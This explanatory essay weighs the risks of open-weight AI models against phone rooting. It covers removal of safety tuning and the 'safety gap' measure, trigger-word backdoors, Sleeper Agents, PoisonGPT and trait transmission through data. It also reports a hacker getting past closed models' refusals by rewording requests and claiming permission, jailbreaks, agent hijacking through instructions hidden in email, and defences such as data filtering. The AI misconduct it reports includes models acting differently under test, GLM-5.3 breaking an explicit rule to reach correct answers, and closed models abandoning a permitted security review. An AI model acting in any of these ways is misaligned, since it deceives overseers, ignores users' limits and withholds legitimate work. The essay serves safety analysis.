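A matching hash shows only that a file is identical to the original, which may itself behave badly. If the hashes differ, the check doesn't show what somebody changed. Compressing a model also changes its hash, so none of the thousands of compressed copies on Hugging Face would match the full-size model they came from. Customers of a hosting company can't run the check because they never receive the file.

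To learn how an altered model behaves, people have to test it or rely on its maker's description, which often lacks detail. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counts about 2,700 models that others had derived from four small open-weight models, and notes that organisations must decide whether to use such models without full details of how they were made.

Full details of a model's training data might not be enough to reveal misalignment. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. This could make the second model misaligned too, although an inspector would have seen only numbers in its training data.

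Testing can also miss misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues produced models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the request, so a tester who never used the word would have found nothing wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it used to be.

A phone's attestation works because the manufacturer has defined in advance what counts as a locked, unmodified phone, but nobody has a comparable definition of unmodified safety behaviour in an AI model.

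### How much the refusals were holding back

A refusal matters more if the model could have given a useful answer. Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, combine the two in a measure they call effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions about a hazardous field that the model answers correctly. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model goes along with. The "safety gap" is how much effective dangerous capability increases when somebody removes the safeguards.

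A hypothetical model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and complies with 5% of dangerous requests has an effective dangerous capability of 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. If removing its safety tuning raises compliance to 90%, the figure becomes 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, a safety gap of 0.51. For a larger hypothetical model with 80% accuracy and the same compliance rates, the figure would rise from 0.04 to 0.72, a gap of 0.68. The larger model therefore looks almost as safe as the smaller one until someone removes the safety tuning.

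The table shows the biology results before and after Dombrowski and colleagues retrained each model to comply. The gaps are calculated from their rounded figures.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Compliance before | Compliance after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 57% | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.32 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 66% | 67% | 3% | 70% | 0.45 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 73% | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 |
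| Llama, 70 billion | 82% | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.49 |
| Llama, 405 billion | 85% | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.65 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 51% | 45% | 74% | 51% | −0.15 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 67% | 75% | 79% | 0.03 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 75% | 75% | 43% | 98% | 0.41 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 81% | 82% | 20% | 95% | 0.62 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 84% | 84% | 21% | 92% | 0.60 |

The gap generally grows with size, though not at every step. It dips for the Llama model with 70 billion weights, which had complied with 18% of the requests before anyone altered it. Removing Llama's refusals barely changed its accuracy, so the safety tuning had been suppressing the models' knowledge without removing it. The retraining also lowered the quality of Llama's answers to ordinary trivia questions by 5 to 23 percentage points, though not every way of removing refusals had this effect.

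The safety gap grows in the Qwen models for a different reason. The two smallest had hardly any refusals to remove, and the smallest became less compliant after training meant to make it more compliant. A small safety gap can therefore mean either that a model is harmless or that it rarely refused requests to begin with.

The measure is also a crude guide to danger. The altered Qwen model with 7 billion weights has an effective dangerous capability of 0.74, higher than the 0.68 of a Llama model more than 50 times its size, because it complies more often, though few people would expect it to give a weapons maker better help. Each question has four choices, so guessing yields 25% accuracy, and a model with no relevant knowledge would still score 0.25 if it complied with everything. Dombrowski and colleagues accept that the product is only a proxy, and that two families of models are too few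 to establish a general rule.

Their practical conclusion is still sound. A developer who tests a model only with its refusals in place learns little about what it could do for someone who removes them. Rooting gives an app much the same rights on a cheap phone as on an expensive one, but the effect of removing safety tuning depends on what the underlying model can do.

### Where agents have a real privileged layer

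An AI agent is a model connected to a program that carries out its requests. The model needs the program to open a file for it. It outputs a request as text, and the program passes the request to the operating system, which checks whether the program's account has permission. The program then gives the model either the file's contents or an error message, also as text.

The check works the same way whatever the weights contain. Suppose someone gives an agent access to a single folder of photographs to sort. If the model, perhaps damaged by careless fine-tuning, tries to read the owner's saved passwords instead, the operating system blocks it because the passwords are outside the folder. Many agents also run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with its own limits on files, programs and network connections.

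These permissions do well on the five questions. They have defined boundaries, each is either granted or withheld, changing one doesn't affect the others, and the computer's owner can inspect and restore them. The nearest equivalent to rooting a phone is therefore giving an agent administrator rights, which is a separate change from removing its safety tuning. An uncensored model in a tight sandbox can do very little, though it may say almost anything. With administrator rights, even an unmodified model that refuses every harmful request may delete its owner's files by mistake.

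A sandbox can have flaws, and it mainly protects the computer and its owner. Whoever controls the machine sets the permissions, so they do not stop an owner who wants the agent to attack somebody else. Permissions also restrict actions regardless of purpose. An agent allowed to send email can send an invoice or a scam, and the operating system cannot distinguish between them. A chatbot can give dangerous advice with no permission beyond displaying text.

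## Who bears the added risk?

Unlocking a phone mostly puts its owner at risk, so the owner has a good claim to make the choice. An open-weight model can also endanger people who had no say, because an attacker can download it and use it against them. In hacking tests in 2026, the best open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models had four to seven months earlier, and their refusals stopped few requests. But there is still little public evidence of serious attacks with these models, and defenders use them too. People who run the models also risk tampered downloads and hidden instructions that make an AI agent act against its user.

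### The ownership argument

The ownership argument is that people who buy a computer own it and should therefore decide what it runs, just as a bookshop's customers, not the bookshop, decide what to write in the margins of their books.

The free software movement, which the programmer Richard Stallman started in 1983, developed this argument furthest. It holds that users should be free to run a program for any purpose, study and change it, and share copies, including changed ones. Without these freedoms, the movement argues, the developer has power over the users. A locked device can take away the freedom to change a program even when its code is public. TiVo's video recorders, for instance, ran on Linux but would not start an edited version of it. The Free Software Foundation responded in 2007 with a new version of its standard licence, which requires makers of consumer devices to give buyers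 what they need to install changed software. Linux kept the older licence, so the new one did little for owners of locked Android phones.

The law professor Jonathan Zittrain made a case that depends less on rights. In *The Future of the Internet—And How to Stop It* (2008), he called the personal computer "generative" because anyone could write software for it without permission, and people used that freedom to make things its manufacturers hadn't planned. He contrasted it with "tethered appliances" such as the first iPhone, which ran only software Apple chose and which Apple could alter after the sale. But the same freedom let people spread viruses, and Zittrain feared that users would tire of them and switch to locked devices. He discussed, as one remedy, dividing a computer into a protected zone for important files and an open zone for experiments.

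The ownership argument applies to open-weight models with little change. The user owns the computer, and the developer has given permission to use the weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use or change. A novelist who removes a model's refusals so that it will help write a convincing poisoner endangers nobody.

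In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points to a benefit beyond private use, because some safety research, including its own, requires access to a model's weights.

However, the argument holds only if whoever makes the decision also bears the risk. Ownership does not guarantee this. The law requires car owners to keep their brakes working, for example, because other people use the road.

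The ownership argument also supports running an altered model more strongly than publishing one. Someone who uploads an altered model supplies it to strangers, who may use it against other people, and the uploader's ownership of their own computer has little bearing on that. The free software movement defends sharing too, but on the separate ground that users should be free to help one another.

### When a phone harms strangers

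Even with phones, the risk does not fall entirely on the owner. An attacker can add a compromised phone to a botnet, a group of remotely controlled devices that can be used to flood a website with traffic. In 2017 several technology companies, including Google, Akamai and Cloudflare, broke up WireX, a botnet of tens of thousands of Android phones. Its malware came in ordinary-looking apps, some from Google's store. Rooting can make an infection worse, but the WireX malware also worked on phones that nobody had rooted.

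Governments sometimes override device owners when their devices harm others. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reported that Canada's intelligence service obtained a court warrant to remove malware from other people's servers, home routers and smart devices. The devices were allegedly part of a botnet that let hackers make their traffic appear to come from an ordinary local home.

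The difference between phones and models is therefore one of degree, but it is large. A rooted phone normally harms strangers only if an attacker takes it over, which its owner also wants to prevent. A criminal who runs an uncensored model wants the harm and profits from it. Each infected phone also adds only one device to a botnet, whereas one copy of a model can help prepare attacks on any number of people.

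### Marginal risk

Criminals broke into computers long before language models existed, so an attack that involves an open-weight model might have happened without it. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do:

marginal risk = harm with the release − harm without it

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) recommended judging open models by their marginal risk. It found that existing research was not good enough to estimate that risk for many kinds of misuse.

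Suppose a country would have 1,000 serious break-ins in a year if a new open-weight model were not released. With the release, attackers use the model in 300 break-ins, 180 of which they would have carried out anyway with other tools, so the model adds 120. Defenders also use the model to find and fix flaws, which prevents 70 break-ins. The total is then 1,000 + 120 − 70 = 1,050, so the marginal risk is 50 break-ins, whereas counting every attack that involved the model would give 300.

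If another developer would have released an equally capable model six months later, this release adds only the break-ins from those six months, about 25. For this reason, developers of open models often point out that a competitor would soon have released something similar. That is a fair point about any one release, but if every developer relies on it, nobody is responsible for the combined harm.

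The net figure also doesn't show who was harmed. The extra 120 break-ins hit different companies from those that avoided the 70, and very few of the companies hit had any influence over the release.

Nobody can observe how much harm would have occurred without the release, so it has to be estimated. One case Uren describes suggests that this harm was already considerable. The security firm OALABS obtained the working files of a hacker who had broken into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He was not very skilled, and he was careless enough to edit his CV on the computer he attacked from. His requests were often vague, and the models supplied the missing steps.

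In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker reworded the request less aggressively and stressed that he had permission to do the work. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own computer. If so, such a model would add little harm in his case, because closed models had already given him what he needed.

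Human skill is also part of the baseline for measuring added risk. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the bugs that the most advanced models find, without using those models.

### How far open models trail at hacking

AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from those a technically minded beginner could solve to those that need an expert. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

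AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The network also had no active defenders, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

The open models were cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. A low price matters to criminals because they can try many targets and need only a few of those attempts to succeed.

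The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2 to be about four months behind. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6, from February. However, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on a test of turning known flaws in browser software into working attacks, compared with 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations.

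Z.AI trained its next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company considered the model capable enough to justify holding back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported Z.AI's own scores, which put GLM-5.3 about level with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but well behind at turning them into working attacks (54.4% to 78.0%).

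Outside tests confirmed a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits (methods of attack through a particular flaw) in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough to be chance. The paper also cites CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

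Lee and Barry (2026) combined results from several tests into one index in their analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The table compares their estimate with the earlier ones.

| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
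| CAISI, several tests | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Lee and Barry, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

One likely reason the stronger model has the longer gap is that Mythos Preview was a large jump for closed models in April. An open model that falls just short of it counts as level with earlier closed models, so a small difference in score can add months to the gap. All but the shortest of these gaps are clearly longer than the three months that Raschka found for general ability in December.

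The months before open models catch up with the best closed ones can help protect potential victims, because defenders with access to the closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar model that no provider monitors. The most capable open models need expensive hardware, but attackers can rent it, and they may not need it for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home graphics card catch up with the best models within a year or less.

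### How much the refusals stopped

A capable model is less useful to attackers if it refuses to help them. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. It also refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks set by the safety organisation SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The most likely explanation is that the model was trained to detect stated bad intentions, which purely technical tasks don't contain.

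The AI security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

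Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in showing that open weights are dangerous and that its own safeguards work. Its findings on GLM-5.3's abilities are still credible, because CAISI, Irregular and Japan's institute also found them strong and do not sell competing models. The contrast with Claude needs more caution, because the hacker in Uren's account got past an older Claude model's safeguards by saying he had permission.

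Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful attempts, the model drew on its memory of the original code, which it could compare with the altered version. Closed models do this too. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw has no clean copy to compare, so such tests may overstate how well models find new flaws.

### Evidence of real attacks

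An open model could harm people who never chose to use it, such as ordinary Firefox users. Firefox and other open-source projects often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and anyone who studies the fix can work out what was wrong. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

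This was a controlled demonstration, and a criminal would still have to lure victims to a malicious website and make use of what the exploit obtained. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, makes this point in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

Lambert had made a broader argument in early October 2026 in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level that made people fear Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, yet there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He thought that even an accidental release of Mythos Preview's weights by Anthropic would have led to more of the kinds of attacks that already happened, rather than a sudden leap in danger. People who warned of disaster had made a testable prediction, and he expected it to fail.

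Later that month, there was a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks that people called "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was "nervous" about it. He also doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming, because the software industry would have to make expensive changes to keep up.

Lambert's observation is strong evidence against the prediction of a sudden disaster, because everyone would have noticed one. It is much weaker evidence against a steady rise in ordinary crime, because a model on a private computer leaves no record with a provider, and victims can rarely tell which model, if any, helped the attacker.

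Criminals may value that privacy more than a slightly better model. The security researcher Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that privately run agents could help criminal groups with many parts of their work at once. He expects them to avoid relying on closed models, where the provider's staff can spot and block them. The hacker who broke into 14 companies apparently was not worried about being detected this way, but an organised gang with more to lose might be.

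### What defenders gain

The July attack during which Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 came from an OpenAI agent. A closed model can therefore also harm outsiders, even without a criminal directing it.

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, describes similar trouble with refusals in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026). He asked two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to check his team's own open-source program for security flaws. One stopped partway, and the other tried to hand the work to a weaker model. His team finished the review with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Ng writes that he cannot think of any security benefit in such refusals.

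The program's code is public, so an attacker could submit the same code with the same request, and the provider would have little way to tell the attacker from the program's developers. If the provider refuses both requests, it protects the program's users from one attacker but leaves the developers worse off. The strongest part of Ng's case is that the refusal achieves little if an attacker can also use GLM-5.2.

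Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers because they are far more numerous, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. He adds that skilled teams of attackers could already break into any organisation they wanted, so AI helps them less. He accepts that attackers can remove a model's safety tuning and train it further for hacking.

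His argument depends on how quickly defenders act. Ament and colleagues' Firefox exploits worked because users had not yet received fixes that the developers had already written. A large software company can scan its code every night and send out updates within days. A hospital with old equipment faces the same attackers but may wait months for an update or never get one.

Defenders can also benefit from closed models. According to Fasano and colleagues, the organisations that Anthropic chose for early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A restricted release gives a head start only to the defenders Anthropic chooses. An open release also reaches volunteer projects that Anthropic might overlook, but it gives attackers access to the same model.

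### Agent hijacking

People who run open models also take on risks themselves, much as phone owners do. One is agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in a web page, email or file make an AI agent act against its user. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements. The agent receives both the request and the email as text, and if it treats both as instructions, it may forward the statements.

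CAISI tested agent hijacking in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. It chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and tried to make the agent carry out four malicious tasks. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system that repeatedly generated new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the American closed models did. This second comparison covered only one malicious task hidden in one type of content, so the ranking is tentative.

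Open models used to do much worse. In September 2025, CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. GLM-5.2's better results suggest that an agent's resistance to hijacking depends a good deal on how the developer trained the model, and that publishing the weights does not in itself make the agent easy to hijack.

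There is no good evidence yet on whether removing safety tuning makes hijacking easier. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its safety tuning in place, and there seems to be no published comparison of the same agent with and without its refusals. Removal could plausibly make some attacks easier, since an uncensored model is less likely to object to an openly harmful instruction in an email. But an instruction to forward a file looks harmless, so to resist it the agent has to recognise that it did not come from the user. Removing refusals might leave that ability intact, or might damage it by accident, because the two depend on the same weights.

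An agent can also disobey its user even when no attacker is involved. Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. The firm advises organisations to test how well a model keeps to such limits before giving it more access or freedom. The same advice applies to closed models, but someone who runs an open model at home has to do the testing alone.

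### Tampered downloads

Loading a downloaded model can expose the user's computer to attack, because some older model file formats can include program code that runs when the file is opened. In *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* (2024), the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models with harmful code on Hugging Face, although some appeared to be researchers' experiments. One gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. The infected add-ons that stole iPhone owners' passwords in 2015 spread in a similar way, with people installing the malware themselves from a community site they trusted.

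Users can largely avoid this danger by using safetensors, a newer format that stores only the weights and a description of them, with no code to run. Hugging Face also scans uploads for known threats. The program that runs the model can still have flaws, and some models come with separate code that the user has to approve.

A safe file format does not protect against harmful behaviour in the weights themselves. *PoisonGPT* describes how the French company Mithril Security altered an open-weight model in 2023 so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that closely resembled the original developer's. The altered model answered other questions normally, and its score on a standard test barely changed. An attacker could make a model recommend a fraudulent investment site or write code with a hidden flaw.

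Further training may not remove such behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. Because the researchers planted it themselves, the experiment does not show how many models on public sites contain anything similar, and nobody has a reliable way to count them.

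The ownership argument works fairly well for these dangers if people run a model only for themselves, because they chose to download it and their own computer is at risk. It works less well if they build the model into a product. A customer who asks a shop's chatbot for advice did not choose the model and usually cannot find out where it came from.

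## Can developers build in protections that users cannot remove?

Nobody has shown how to give a leading model's downloadable weights a lock like a phone's. A phone's lock depends on hardware that the owner cannot easily alter, whereas someone who holds a model's weights controls every step of the calculation. Developers can still make dangerous knowledge harder to restore, most effectively by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. In tests, this has withstood far more retraining than defences added later. But in 2026 researchers estimated that the computing time to undo it in one fairly small model would cost less than $100. Obtaining suitable material for the retraining is a larger obstacle. This helps to prevent users from restoring specialised biological knowledge but probably does much less to limit hacking.

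### Why a phone's lock holds

A phone can enforce a lock against its owner because the operating system does not control every part of the phone. The owner can replace all of Android without altering the read-only start-up program, the fuses or the secure environment. If the manufacturer offers no way to unlock the bootloader, the owner has to find a flaw in it or attack the chip.

A set of weights is a file of numbers with no hardware of its own, and the user supplies both the computer and the program that runs the model. A developer could write a program that checks for permission before running the model, but the user could run the same weights with a different program. The developer could also train the model to work only when it receives a password, but the user could remove that behaviour with further training because it is stored in the weights. A file also cannot keep a permanent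 record of tampering like the one Samsung's Knox fuse keeps.

### Locking a model to hardware

A developer could build something closer to a phone's lock by never giving users usable weights. With hardware locking, a model runs only on approved, secure chips. Casper and colleagues consider the need for specialised hardware a significant barrier, especially for developers with less money, and expect the method to suit niche uses at best. Tse and colleagues describe a related method that encrypts the weights and has the graphics processor manage the keys. They call it promising, but say nobody has demonstrated it at the scale of the leading models.

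Homomorphic encryption would not require the special chips. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so people could hold an encrypted model that accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted. According to Casper and colleagues, existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro has tens of thousands of times as many.

The developer could also keep part of the model on its own server and publish the rest. The two parts would have to communicate for every token, which would slow the model down. If the missing part is small, attackers can reconstruct it fairly easily, at least in the small models that researchers have studied.

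Casper and colleagues point out that none of these would be an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users could not run the full model independently. The free software movement's objection to TiVo would also apply, since people would own the machine but could not change what it runs.

### What the main defences try to make costly

A developer who publishes ordinary weights has to build the protection into the weights. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can at best make removing it onerous. The main approaches differ in what an attacker has to do.

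Filtering removes hazardous documents before training starts. To add the missing knowledge, an attacker has to collect suitable material and train the model on it.

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. If it worked perfectly, an attacker would again have to teach the model the subject from scratch. In practice, much of the knowledge seems to remain. Tse and colleagues report that very light retraining, even on unrelated material, has defeated some of the best methods.

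Tamper-resistant training tries to make retraining less effective at removing safeguards. In one version, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack makes less progress. The aim is to bring the effort of removing a safeguard closer to that of training the model again.

Results have fallen well short of that aim. Casper and colleagues note that the inventors of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers test them, even the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps, where a step is one update of the weights. One reason may be that each defence prepares a model for a narrow range of attacks, and outside testers try different ones. The few methods that held out longer usually damaged the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tampering also defeated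 all five specially protected models in the TamperBench tests.

*Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the research group EleutherAI, argues that suppressing knowledge after training is plausible only when people use a model through an interface its developer monitors. Open-weight models have no such interface, so the group looked at what happens before training.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that had never learned hazardous biology would resist tampering better than one whose developer suppressed the knowledge afterwards. Researchers from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from unfiltered text and the others from filtered versions.

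The filter had two stages. A program searched each document for terms associated with biological threats and flagged any document that contained at least two. A small AI model then judged whether the flagged documents were hazardous. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main part of training and 9% in the final part. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

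The researchers measured the result with harmless questions on subjects close to biological weapons. On the original multiple-choice questions, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also created a harder version in which the model never saw the options together.

On the harder version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They still did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. However, O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests miss.

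Researchers compared filtering a model's training data with circuit breaking, a method that alters a finished model to scramble how it processes a chosen subject. The two worked about equally well before any tampering. But when the team retrained the models on biology text, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of retraining, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after training.

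Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text also quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. A hospital that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own records is therefore much less likely to restore hazardous knowledge by accident, though it could still weaken the model's refusals.

The team also taught models false information about biological threats, aiming to do more than keep them ignorant. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and often raised the models' scores on the test. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

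These were research models and were not competitive products. None had the training that turns a model into a chatbot, and the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the original hazard test. O'Brien and colleagues caution that a different attack could probably recover more than theirs did.

### When the user supplies the missing information

A filtered model can still explain information missing from its training data if the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of another AI model and gave the filtered models a passage containing each answer, and the models did well. Circuit breaking could prevent this because it interferes with how a model processes the subject, not only with the information it retains from training. Combining it with filtering therefore gave broader protection than either method alone.

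No defence worked when the team combined fine-tuning with supplied information, probably because fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking and the supplied text provides the knowledge that filtering left out.

How much this matters depends on how much the model helps someone who already has the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right passage can read it without a model, so the extra help may be limited. But their questions were deliberately easy for anyone who had the passage. A real project would involve finding many sources, judging which are reliable and working out how they fit together. Human experts are better than novices at this kind of search, and Casper and colleagues think the same could be true of models. If so, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge would be a worse research assistant. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. The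 question matters more as agents that search the web become common.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by Thinking Machines, an AI company that releases open-weight models, offers an explanation for why filtering training data works in biology. Much of the hazardous knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, such as the conditions under which a procedure works. A model learns these from particular documents and cannot easily derive them by reasoning. Removing those documents therefore keeps most of the hazardous knowledge out of the model, and people who use the model for other work lose little.

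Hacking skill is harder to separate from ordinary coding skill. To explain why a program crashes when someone enters a very long name, a model has to have learned how programs use memory. An attacker may exploit the same error. Models learn about memory use from manuals, discussions of bugs and published security fixes, and a coding model trained without these would be much worse at its job. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering training data can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

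Filtering can also be too narrow. Casper and colleagues report that it seems to work less well for niche topics than for whole fields. This may be because a model can fill a small gap from what it knows about the surrounding subject. Thinking Machines raises the same concern about more capable models, which might work out the missing facts by general reasoning.

Filtering training data does not seem to work well for general behaviour either. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that filtered out toxic and other harmful text. After safety tuning, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. Models may need some exposure to harmful language to recognise and avoid it, whereas a missing scientific fact stays missing until somebody supplies it.

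### Newer tests

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering on models that work with proteins instead of words. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, leaving viral proteins out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models were worse at predicting features of viral proteins, and the loss was greater in larger models. Performance on other proteins hardly changed.

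Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost ability. Retraining the largest model took less than $80 of computing time. The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. The $80 figure excludes the cost of finding the data, because most of the relevant protein data is already public.

They also estimated that reversing the filter in Deep Ignorance would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already had suitable material and the skill to use it. They assume that recovering the lost knowledge takes about 10,000 training steps. The Deep Ignorance result is therefore best understood as a measure of how long the protection lasted, not as evidence that it would have held indefinitely.

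AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), a summary of the protein research, notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model's weights. The protein results weaken that justification where anyone can download the data that was filtered out. However, the models learned little about a missing family of viruses from data on the others, so controlling access to the most dangerous data could protect a filtered model for longer.

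In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering by also suppressing the filtered subject during training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After filtering out medical documents, they used some of them at regular intervals to train the model not to predict medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size.

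| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

With suppression during training, the largest model needed about 20 times as much retraining to relearn the material, while unlearning afterwards made it need only 50% more. General performance barely changed, though the model became somewhat worse at biology. But every model eventually caught up, and even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the tokens used in the largest model's original training. Glarou and Jaggi say they aim to make relearning harder, not to prevent it.

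These token counts are far below the 300 million in Deep Ignorance, but they are not directly comparable because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text, while Deep Ignorance measured how well a model answered questions.

It is hard to predict from these experiments how well filtering would work in the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the models in Deep Ignorance. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more data to recover. Glarou and Jaggi found that larger models protected by filtering alone needed slightly less data, although recovery still took more computation because a larger model does more arithmetic per token. The disappointing result for OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose larger version has about 120 billion weights, is another reason for caution, though that particular filter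 may be at fault.

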